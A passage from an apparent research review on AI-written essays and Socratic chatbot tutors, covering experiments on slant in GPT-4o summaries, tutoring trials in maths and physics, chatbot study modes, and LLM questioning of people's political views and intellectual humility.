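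A wrong guess may do little harm when the essay corrects a common mistake. In Danielson and colleagues' analysis, refutation texts had about the same advantage whether or not the researchers excluded people whose beliefs were already accurate. Guessing is probably harder on an open question, where readers may have good reasons the writer didn't think of.

An essay also can't make the reader produce an answer. The writer can add "before reading on, guess how many jobs were lost", but the reader can skip the guess, and nobody will correct a wrong one. Producing an answer may do more than help memory. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes many experiments in which researchers got people to think harder about a message, for instance by making the topic personally relevant. The harder people thought, the bigger the advantage of strong arguments over weak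 ones. Having to reply to a question could have a similar effect. Trials of essays against chatbots, discussed later, test whether conversation helps in practice.

### How model-written essays go wrong

An essay can be slanted even if every fact in it is accurate, because the writer chooses what to emphasise and which words to use. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of slant affects readers. They recruited a sample of 1,912 people chosen to resemble the US population and had them read summaries of two little-known events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

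Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. By default, the researchers told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher, but they also had it write versions with a liberal or conservative slant. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

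| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

The default summaries shifted opinions roughly half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant and all the facts were accurate.

The default result is fairly weak evidence, though. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 480 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 SD but not 0.14 SD. The default summaries also had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. That is less surprising because these subgroups were smaller, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. The deliberately liberal summaries did shift all three.

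The comparison shows only that GPT-4o's default summaries and Wikipedia's had different effects, since Wikipedia might have its own slant. However, supplementary analyses found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even with simpler instructions. Newer models may lean differently.

The effect probably depends on how much people already know. Dolan (2026) reported in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell expects summaries of famous events like the September 11 attacks would have had no effect, because people already have firm views about them. The minimum wage falls between familiar and unfamiliar topics, since many people have a firm opinion about the policy but have never heard of the studies.

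A slanted essay can still teach people a lot. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI summaries recalled more facts than people who read Wikipedia or expert blog posts, even when the summaries were slanted. A designer who tested only recall would have chosen the AI summaries and missed the slant. The designer could catch it by asking people on each side whether the essay puts their argument as well as they would.

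Another fault is prose so smooth that it hides uncertainty. "Research suggests that the increase had minimal effects on employment" is easy to read, but it doesn't show that one team's estimate of the job losses is more than ten times the other's. Readers may also mistake easy reading for understanding, which may be why users of the plain chatbot in Eleftheriou and colleagues' study rated their understanding so highly. The essay should give the estimates and say whose they are. This doesn't seem to make a text less convincing. In O'Keefe's analyses, messages that named their sources were slightly more persuasive than those that didn't (about 0.14 SD, from 13 studies), and so were messages that spelled out their arguments (about 0.28 SD, from 18 studies).

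Models can also hedge so much that they never reach a conclusion. "The effects are complex and depend on many factors" is true of almost any policy, and no evidence could show it to be wrong. Across 17 experiments, messages that stated their conclusion were about 0.2 SD more persuasive than the same messages without it, and the advantage seemed to be no smaller among people who started out opposed. This is evidence against leaving out the conclusion to avoid seeming pushy or to let readers work it out for themselves. Readers also can't decide how much confidence to put in a conclusion they haven't been given.

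### A procedure for a strong essay

1. State the answer and the confidence in it within the first few sentences, with a number if possible. If experts mostly agree, say so here in a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence about how expert opinion divides.
2. Give the best opposing argument, in words that its supporters would accept, and say who makes it. If the main obstacle is a factual mistake, state the mistake and immediately say that it is wrong.
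3. Reply with evidence. If the reply turns out to be weak, admit it, then go back and lower the confidence in step 1.
4. Say what evidence would change the conclusion, and by roughly how much.

Support for the first three steps is indirect, because it comes from experiments on persuasion and science teaching. The case for the fourth is mostly common sense. Someone who knows what would change the conclusion also knows what it depends on, and can revise it when new evidence comes out.

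An essay on California's fast-food wage can follow all four steps in about 200 words (the probabilities here are only for illustration):

> California's $20 minimum wage probably reduced fast-food employment only slightly. I think there's about a 70 percent chance that the reduction was less than 2 percent. The best reason to doubt this is a study by Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, who estimate that employment was about 3.5 percent lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. If they are right, thousands of people are out of work because of the law. Dube used the same government data but compared California with a mix of places whose earlier employment trends matched the state's, and found a loss of about 0.3 percent. None of 32 versions of that analysis gave a loss much above 2 percent. Reich used payroll records and counts of people entering restaurants, and found no reduction.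 I'm not 90 percent confident because all 32 versions come from one economist and could share a flaw. If an independent team repeated Dube's analysis and found a loss near 3 percent, I'd lower my estimate from 70 percent to about 40. Whether the law was a good idea also depends on how you weigh higher pay for the workers against higher prices for their customers.

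## Teaching by questions when the answer is known

A tutor that asks questions can reveal what the user believes and get them to produce an answer, which an essay can't do. The best tests of these tutors come from mathematics and programming, where the tutor has the right answer and researchers can measure what people have learned.

### How a Socratic tutor works

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, built an LLM tutor that taught adults to write equations for fences. The procedure is simple enough to copy:

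1. The user attempts the problem before getting any help.
2. An ordinary program, not the LLM, checks the answer and chooses which instructions to send to the LLM.
3. If the answer is wrong, the LLM receives the problem, the correct answer, an explanation of it and the conversation so far. It works out where the user went wrong and asks a smaller question, in two to four sentences, without giving the answer.
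4. The user replies, and the program checks again. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.
5. After six replies without a correct equation, the instructions change, and the LLM gives the answer and explains it step by step.
6. Whenever the user gets the equation right, the LLM confirms it, briefly explains why it is right, and stops.

In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y. One of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y. When it then asked how the gate changes the amount of fencing, the participant went back to x + 2y = 500, explaining that "we don't need that side". The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire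 side or just a 10-foot section, and the participant wrote the correct equation.

The first answer didn't show what the mistake was, because someone who had miscounted the sides of a rectangle could have written the same thing. Two questions revealed that the participant thought the gate replaced the whole side. Someone writing an explanation instead would have had to guess this. However, the last question, how to write the side "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening", contained most of the solution. The participant may have understood the problem by then or may just have followed the hint.

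### What the fence experiment found

Asher and colleagues recruited 400 American adults online who had all just failed a similar problem about a fence along a river. They practised on three problems and were randomly assigned one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw a general explanation and a diagram. A third saw the same explanation and, if they made a mistake, two or three sentences about it from an LLM. The fourth group got the Socratic tutor.

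Everyone then took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems. One was about a fence with a missing side, like the problem they had failed at the start, and one combined several features.

| Feedback | Practised types | Missing side | Combined features | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
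| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Explanation of own mistake | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

The tutor guided people to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64 percent). On the practised types, the tutored group scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the two groups that read explanations, or a little less than one extra mark out of nine (0.24 SD, p = .048). The differences on the other two questions were not significant, and the people who had seen only the correct answers had the highest average on the question that combined features.

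The gain is real evidence that the tutor improves learning, but it is fragile. The p-value is barely below .05, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half an SD. The headline comparison also slightly overstates the tutor's advantage, because the group that read about their own mistakes did poorly. Compared with the general explanation alone, the tutor led by 6 points, or about 0.16 SD. However, Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted that the tutor would not improve learning, so they weren't looking for this gain.

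An LLM's comments on each person's own mistake added no detectable benefit to the fixed explanation. This is mildly encouraging for essay writers, who can't tailor their text to each reader. If the tutor did help, it probably did so by getting people to try again rather than by giving them better-targeted information.

People who used the tutor also found the session less frustrating than the explanation groups did, by 0.39 SD, even though it took nearly twice as long. They felt better prepared for the test by 0.52 SD, about twice the measured gain, so how much people felt they had learned would again have been a poor guide to how much they had.

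### Whether extra time explains the gain

The Socratic group practised for about six minutes longer than the groups that read explanations. Those groups took about seven minutes to do three problems, so they could have tried two or three more in the extra time. That additional practice alone might have raised their scores by 9 points. Asher and colleagues acknowledge this and predict that, given equal time, the tutor would still do better for people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this prediction.

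Within the Socratic group, people who corrected more of their errors also did better on the test. This doesn't show that correcting errors raised their scores, because quick learners would do both. The tutor also differed from the explanations in several ways at once: it made people try again, broke the problem into parts, responded to what they wrote, and encouraged them. A program that only displayed "not quite, try again" might produce some of the same gain for much less money, although the tutor cost only about 12 cents per person.

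*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) did hold time constant. The study gave 2,383 students an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos between two practice tests for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Scores rose by about 6 percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the videos, and about as much as with human tutoring. Because the videos taught nothing about the GRE, the study shows that an hour with an AI tutor is useful, but not that it is more useful than an hour with a good book. The tutors also had only light instructions and could explain things directly at any time.

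A study in a physics course compares conversation and text more closely. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026) randomly assigned nine classes, with 86 students in total, to a worked example delivered by a chatbot, a matching worked example as ordinary text, or a lecture script. Four weeks later, the chatbot and text groups did not differ significantly, while the text group did clearly better than the lecture script group. Many students had dropped out by then and the groups had differed from the start, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the chatbot and text versions. When students later chose their own homework materials, between 62 and 71 percent of each group used only the text version, and at most 8 percent used only the chatbot.

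### Weaker results in schools

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available in a chat window. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

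The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD a year over the two years, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year alone. Those averages include students who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises 0.14 SD, the implied effect of taking part for a full year. It is reasonable to want an estimate of that effect, but 0.14 SD would be too high if students kept benefiting after they left. None of these figures isolates the effect of the AI tutor, Khanmigo. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI imply similar gains from the same hours of practice, so Khanmigo may have added little or nothing.

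Students hardly used Khanmigo. Although 96 percent sent it at least one message, the median student didn't write to it in 83 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The trial is therefore a better test of offering students a tutor than of tutoring them. The fence tutor, by contrast, started a conversation after every attempt. Having Khanmigo speak first might not be enough to get students to use it, since Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it after Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default in January 2026.

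A trial in UK classrooms had better results with a tutor that stepped in when a student's wrong answer revealed a misconception. The software could then open a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the researchers prompted LearnLM to be Socratic and gave it an explanation of the misconception, while a human tutor supervised. Students in the LearnLM sessions did at least as well as those with human tutors alone, according to Oreopoulos and Low's summary. The supervision makes it hard to know how an unsupervised chatbot would do.

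Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in high school mathematics. According to summaries by Asher and colleagues and by Oreopoulos and Low, students with an unrestricted chatbot solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. Students who used a version that gave hints avoided this harm, but they learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes.

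Other studies suggest that easy answers can do harm. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people practised fractions with an AI assistant and 318 practised without one. After the researchers removed the assistant, the people who had used it gave up more readily and did worse. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from a mathematics platform to show that, after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems in supervised tests but appeared to do better when unsupervised. This evidence is weaker because a lot else changed in schools after 2022.

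Direct answers don't always hurt, though. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial at Jinan University in China in which medical students revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet resources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without ChatGPT. These students may plausibly have used the chatbot to understand the material, whereas students with a set of problems to finish can use it to avoid the work.

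### Questions compared with direct help

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in a graduate robotics course in Switzerland. One answered students' requests with questions. The other responded directly, but only after the student had written a clear request that showed some thought. The analysis covered the 66 students who attended the third of three lab sessions.

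In the first session, the Socratic group did 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks. The two groups learned about equally in the first two sessions. In the third, the Socratic group's test scores improved by 0.72 SD more than the other group's. But the Socratic group had started that session 0.52 SD behind, so it finished only about 0.2 SD ahead, and some of the improvement may be due to the tendency of low scores to rise on a second test. The Socratic group was also more likely to ask for explanations when later given an unrestricted chatbot. If that lasts, it could matter more than the test scores.

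In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2027) had 20 graduate students write mathematics problems and revise them with help from GPT-4o, which sometimes asked two guiding questions and sometimes offered two rewritten versions. Revising with the questions took longer and improved the problems less. But students could copy wording from the rewritten versions, and the study did not test whether they could write better problems on their own afterwards.

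Direct help seems to produce better work sooner, while the case for asking questions instead depends on what people can do later without the chatbot. If someone needs to know by tonight whether a landlord can keep a deposit, the chatbot should probably just give the answer.

### How tutoring by questions fails

A smaller question may still be too hard for someone who couldn't solve the original problem, and then they have failed several times instead of once. In the fence experiment, participants never reached a correct answer after 75 of the 206 errors. A question can also be too easy, which wastes the time of someone who needed only a small hint. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (de Souza, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), six judges tried ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in 2025 as tutors for beginner programmers. The models behaved much alike when they taught with examples or analogies, but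 their Socratic tutoring depended more on the initial prompt, so a designer should test the exact instructions with the exact model. The limit of six replies is a crude but sensible protection because it works even when the model misjudges what the user knows.

Users may also give the tutor very little to work with. Oreopoulos and Low classified the messages that students sent to Khanmigo:

| Kind of message | Share |
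|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The first row isn't necessarily bad. If a tutor asks for the length of a side, "10" is a good reply, but it shows little about the student's reasoning. Questions whose short answers distinguish between possible mistakes would help, like the one about whether the gate takes up the entire side. They won't help with students who want to finish and leave. One student, in the paper's paraphrase, asked for the answer because "I already got it wrong". Khan told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters".

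The tutor may also give the answer away. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) tested models on 10,512 questions from pupils on a science platform, and every model used the key scientific terms in its first reply more than 96 percent of the time. For example, if a child asks why the sky is blue, the model mentions Rayleigh scattering right away. A model can name a term without explaining it, and some of the models tested were fairly small, so this figure may exaggerate the problem.

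A program can search each draft reply for the answer before the user sees it. This works when the answer is an equation or a technical term, but it wouldn't have caught the fence tutor's hint about subtracting the opening.

### Study modes in the main chatbots

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have modes that teach partly by asking questions. ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, breaks a topic into parts, asks guiding questions and checks the user's understanding. OpenAI built it by adding instructions to the ordinary model, and said this approach would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes". The Decoder reported that users could turn the mode off at any time, so a student who disliked the questions could quickly get a direct answer.

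OpenAI has since done more to steer teenagers towards Study Mode. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that direct users to Study Mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework. Teenagers or their parents can also schedule "Study Hours", when the mode is on by default. ChatGPT for Teens is now the default for accounts OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s, and in October the company announced new flashcards and quizzes for it in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. OpenAI mentions "promising gains in student performance" from its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but the August announcement gives no figures.

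Gemini's Guided Learning mixes questions with explanations. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* includes an account of it explaining a concept and then testing whether the user has understood. VentureBeat says Claude's learning modes emphasise "guided discovery over immediate solutions". *Study Modes*, by Edtech Insiders, reports a brief trial of all three chatbots' modes in 2025, in which the modes asked more than one question at a time and often replied to a short question with at least 150 to 200 words. The models have changed since then, but a designer should still check for both problems. The fence tutor's limit of two to four sentences seems about right.

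### What carries over to contested questions

Leading questions are legitimate in the fence problem because the tutor knows the answer and the user can check it. Once the user has written 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, they can draw the yard and add up the sides rather than having to trust the tutor.

A learner can work out some parts of a contested question. For example, a tutor could ask someone who accepts The Sling's figure of $7,200 a year for each fast-food worker to redo the calculation with a pay rise of 8 percent. Other facts can only be looked up, such as how many people the Congressional Budget Office expects a $17 minimum wage to lift out of poverty. For these, the tutor should ask for one guess at most and then give the number.

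Leading questions are also defensible when experts have settled a question that the public still disputes. If a user thinks the sun caused recent global warming, the tutor could ask what would happen to the upper atmosphere if the sun were getting brighter. The user might reasonably say that it would warm too, and the tutor could then explain that the stratosphere has cooled. But the user has to take that measurement on trust, and may have reasons to resist the conclusion. The people in the fence experiment had no long-held belief about x + 2y = 500 to defend. A sceptic who can see where the questions are leading may leave, so the 64 percent success rate is probably too high for this kind of question.

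On an open question, the procedure fails at step 2, because no program can mark "California's $20 wage cost few jobs" right or wrong. A designer could put a preferred conclusion in place of the correct answer, and the same instructions would lead users towards it whether it was true or false. This could be worse than a one-sided essay, which states its conclusion openly, because people who reach a conclusion by answering questions may think they found it themselves. The share of "errors" resolved would then measure only how often users came to agree with the designer.

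A tutor can look for weaknesses in an argument without knowing which conclusion is right. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which students wrote essays on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. One chatbot diagnosed problems in each student's argument and asked critical questions about them, while another, built on the same model, gave general tutoring. Questioning people in this way about their own contested views needs a different procedure from teaching a known answer, because the aim is not to lead them to a particular conclusion.

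Several features of the fence tutor don't require a known answer. A chatbot can ask for the user's view before giving its own, ask one short question at a time, and stop withholding information after a fixed number of replies. On an open question, it would end by giving the competing estimates and its own confidence, as a strong essay does. Six replies may be too many, though, because the fence participants were paid $4 for about 20 minutes, while someone who asks a single question about the minimum wage can close the window.

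The fence tutor's gain was also limited to the kinds of problem people had practised. Someone who understands the minimum-wage debate should be able to apply its arguments to a case they haven't seen, such as the only large hotel in a remote town. The closest equivalent in the fence experiment was the question that combined several features. The Socratic group scored 42 percent on it, and the people who saw only correct answers scored 46 percent.

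## Questioning people about their own contested views

When a question has no agreed answer, a chatbot can still ask people what they think, why they think it and what would change their minds. These questions are meant to help people find the weak points in their own arguments and adjust their confidence accordingly.

### A procedure without an answer key

1. Ask for the claim, in a form specific enough to be right or wrong, and for the user's confidence in it from 0 to 100 percent.
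2. Ask for the main reason, then for how it would work in practice, step by step.
3. Ask for the strongest objection, in words an opponent would accept. If the user can't think of one, supply it.
4. Ask what evidence would change the user's mind, and by how much.
5. Ask for a new confidence rating, and make it clear that keeping the old one is fine.

The chatbot should give the competing estimates and its own view only after step 5. Otherwise the new rating will partly measure whether the user agrees with the chatbot.

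Suppose a user writes that California's $20 fast-food wage "obviously killed jobs". The chatbot asks what share of jobs, and the user says at least 5 percent, with 85 percent confidence, because restaurants have thin profit margins. The chatbot then asks what an owner would do in the first month after the pay rise. The user says the owner would cut staff or maybe raise prices, but isn't sure which would come first. Asked for the strongest objection, the user suggests that if every chain has to pay more, they can all raise prices together. The user says their confidence would drop below 50 percent if payroll records showed that fast-food employment had kept pace with similar states, and now rates it at 60 percent.

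The chatbot now gives the two competing estimates, 3.5 and 0.3 percent. Both are below 5 percent, so even 60 percent confidence was too high. The questions were right to lower the user's confidence, but giving the two estimates instead would probably have lowered it more. The questions also had this effect before the user had learned anything about California, and they might have done the same to someone whose confidence was justified.

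On a moral question, the first and fourth steps need changing. A user who says that the government shouldn't interfere with a wage two adults have agreed on is stating a principle, not making a prediction, so the chatbot should ask how strongly they support it. Instead of asking for evidence, it can ask about hard cases, such as whether the user would say the same if the town had only one employer, or if the agreed wage were $2 an hour. The user may qualify the principle or accept the awkward result, and the chatbot shouldn't treat either as the right answer.

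### Explaining how a policy works

The second half of step 2 comes from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. For example, people overrate how well they could explain a zipper. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people also overrate their understanding of policies, and whether discovering this makes them less extreme.

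In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then tried to explain how two of the policies work and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among the 87 people who had also stated their positions beforehand, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a possible 3.

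The second experiment, with 112 people, compared explaining a policy with listing reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons did less than explaining to reduce people's sense of understanding, and it did not make their positions more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues point out that a reason can appeal to a value or a feeling, which requires no knowledge of how the policy works. In the third experiment, people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

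Later researchers have confirmed that people feel they understand policies less after trying to explain them, but not that their positions become more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third with 343. People again reported understanding less after explaining, but their positions were as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, ran three larger studies with 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that positions were more extreme when people explained the policies. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, hoped that exposing people's illusion of understanding would reduce their prejudice against groups who seem to think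 differently, but their first experiment, with 296 people, did not support this.

People whose felt understanding falls furthest also tend to end up with milder views, which is one argument for a link between the two effects. Fernbach and colleagues found this pattern, and *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* describes a similar one for opinions about pandemic restrictions. But the pattern may arise because open-minded people are more willing both to admit ignorance and to soften their views. The replications make that explanation more likely, because felt understanding fell in them but positions did not change.

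The effect that survived is the more useful one for calibration. Someone who finds they can't explain how a pay rise leads to layoffs has learned something about their own knowledge, whether or not they change sides. However, Fernbach and colleagues didn't test what people knew, so the lower ratings may not have been more accurate. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Budge and colleagues, 2023) reports that trying to explain one thing can also expose the illusion of understanding something unrelated. Part of the effect may therefore be a general loss of confidence, which wouldn't help people identify which of their beliefs are shaky.

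The wording of the question matters too. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people can mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts work, and "How does this work?" could be asking about either. Similarly, a user could answer "How does the minimum wage work?" by saying that employers must pay at least $20. A better question is what happens between the pay rise and the first lost job.

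Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce one older finding, that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. A chatbot that only asks users why they hold a view and praises their answer may therefore strengthen that view.

### The deliberation.io experiments

The largest test of Socratic questioning on political issues took place on deliberation.io, an open-source website for public consultations. Organisers can combine opinion polls, votes on other people's comments and a module in which an LLM questions participants about their opinions (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025, *DELIBERATION.IO*). *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with a total of 5,000 participants.

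The first was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. The registered plan, Braley's *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025), has five conditions:

| Condition | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an LLM's open questions about their argument. The LLM gave no opinions. |
| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI |
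| Emotion regulation | Talked with an LLM about their feelings on the issue and how to manage them |
| Grammar correction | Wrote with an LLM that corrected only their language |
| Waiting | Waited two minutes while a page loaded |

The wait lasted two minutes because the paragraph or the Socratic dialogue took that long on average. Conversations that short have time for perhaps two or three of the five steps above.

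Even so, people with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after the reflective paragraph, the emotional conversation or the grammar correction. The second experiment compared the Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, and they also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines. The effects were largest on abortion, where the two parties had initially agreed most. A month later, the effects had only partly persisted, and there was little sign that they had spread to other issues.

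The working paper's abstract describes the effects but not their sizes. The registered plan gives some idea of how small they could be. It allowed for 300 people per condition in the first experiment, enough to reliably detect a difference of 6 to 10 percentage points in how many people compromised. The second experiment, with a planned 2,000 people per condition, could detect a difference as small as about 0.09 standard deviations if it pooled all three issues, so a significant result there could be too small for any one user to notice.

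### Whether moderation shows better reasoning

The two main outcomes in the registered plan were how thoughtful people's arguments were and how far people moved towards a compromise. The Socratic dialogue moved people towards a compromise, but *Beyond argumentation* attributes this to people considering more alternative perspectives, not to better arguments.

Considering other perspectives has some value in itself. But the evidence that people did so comes from the transcripts, and someone answering a question about the other side will naturally mention it. Passing an Ideological Turing Test a week later would be more convincing evidence.

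Some of the gap could also come from the comparison groups becoming more extreme, rather than the Socratic group becoming more moderate. People who wrote the reflective paragraph spent their two minutes supporting their own view, and those who had their grammar corrected probably did much the same. If justifying a belief strengthens it, both groups may have become more extreme. Comparing the Socratic group with the people who only waited would help to settle this.

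Moderation was concentrated among people who started with low confidence in their positions, people who readily took cues from political leaders, and people who had little contact with the other party. People with extreme views and high confidence need a lesson in calibration more than the first group does, because they have more to correct. The second group may have been picking up hints from the chatbot about which answers were expected. Participants felt as much in control as those in the other conditions did, but people can follow a hint without noticing it.

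Moderate opinions don't guarantee tolerance either. Argyle (2025) found that persuasive messages from AI moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on their democratic reciprocity, which is roughly a willingness to tolerate political opponents.

A designer can check whether the questions make people doubt even well-supported claims by asking the same questions about a settled one, such as the claim that humans caused recent warming. A good procedure should leave people's confidence in that claim almost unchanged, or raise it among those who doubted the claim for poor reasons.

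### Teaching humility directly

A chatbot could try to make people more willing to question their opinions in general, instead of questioning them about one issue. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested this with 400 American adults and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Half the participants had a conversation about intellectual humility in three stages of about four minutes each. They first explained in their own words what it means to know the limits of their knowledge, to be open to opposing views and to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. Then they applied these ideas to situations the chatbot described, and finally came up with their own examples. Each chatbot reply was about 20 to 40 words long and ended with one question that built on the participant's last answer.

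The other half talked to the same model for a similar time about their experience of American health care, their experience of firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", before the conversation, straight after it and two weeks later.

On the 7-point scale, the humility group's average rose by 0.26 points and the control group's by 0.07. The difference of 0.19 was the same two weeks later, when the researchers still had complete data for 346 people. About 14.5 percent of the humility group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5 percent of the control group.

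Mahjabin and Baten report an immediate effect of 0.46 SD. They seem to have divided the difference by the standard deviation of how much people changed. Dividing by the standard deviation of starting scores, which is more usual, gives about 0.25 SD. That would still be a good result for twelve minutes, especially if it lasts.

The questionnaire matches the lesson too closely. The chatbot taught people that they should revise their beliefs when they see strong evidence, and the researchers then asked whether they reconsider their opinions when they see new evidence. People may have learned which answers sound humble. Mahjabin and Baten reply that the questionnaire is well tested, that scores on such scales correlate with humble behaviour, and that no good behavioural test exists yet. They are right that politeness in an argument, for instance, could come from a dislike of conflict rather than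 humility. But a designer who cares about calibration could skip measuring humility and compare people's Brier scores on a set of factual claims before and after the conversation.

The control conversation shows that not just any chat with an AI makes people humbler. It doesn't help to choose a format either, because a one-page essay on intellectual humility might have worked just as well as the questions.

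### Asking users to write both sides

Another way to get people to examine a view is to have them write a debate between its supporters and opponents. Zavala and Kuhn (2017), in *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, gave 60 undergraduates the same list of a city's problems and the promises of two candidates for mayor. Half wrote a debate between two television commentators who backed different candidates, and the rest wrote an essay on the merits of each candidate. Everyone then wrote a two-minute speech for their preferred candidate.

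The speeches were about equally long, but the students who had written dialogues gave more substantive ones. They mentioned an average of 2.07 of the city's problems, compared with 1.23 for the essay group, and 3.53 of the candidates' proposals, compared with 2.27. Twenty percent of the dialogue group made an unsupported claim, such as that a candidate was simply the better one, compared with 60 percent of the essay group.

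The students also read two historians' conflicting accounts of an imaginary war and explained why the accounts differed. Zavala and Kuhn classed 8 of the 30 essay writers and none of the dialogue writers as absolutists, who think of knowledge as facts that people can establish with certainty. Thirteen essay writers and 18 dialogue writers weighed the accounts by their evidence. The remaining 9 essay writers and 12 dialogue writers thought each account was just one person's opinion. That view is no improvement over absolutism when the question is settled, because one account may be wrong.

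These are large differences for a task that took less than an hour, but the experiment had only 30 students per group and no test beforehand. The dialogue group also had to write the best-argued debate they could between two evenly matched experts, while the essay group only had to consider the candidates' merits. An essay task that asked for the best case on each side might have narrowed the gap. The candidates were fictional, so nobody had an existing opinion to defend. The experiment needs to be repeated with more people and a real dispute.

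Some related evidence supports this. *Argumentative Reasoning*, a review of how people learn to argue, reports that school programmes built around dialogue have improved students' essays, which otherwise tend to leave out the opposing side. But these programmes involve real discussions between students and can last for years.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had people argue for or against their own view on real disputes, such as whether all American voters should be able to vote by mail. Participants either wrote an essay or argued with a chatbot that took the other side. When people argued against their own view, those who wrote an essay reported understanding their opponents better than those who used the chatbot, by 0.53 SD. When people argued for their own view, those who used the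 chatbot reported better understanding, by 0.74 SD. One explanation is that someone has to make the opposing case, and users may make it better without a chatbot interrupting to defend the view they already hold. But only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays, so both estimates are rough.

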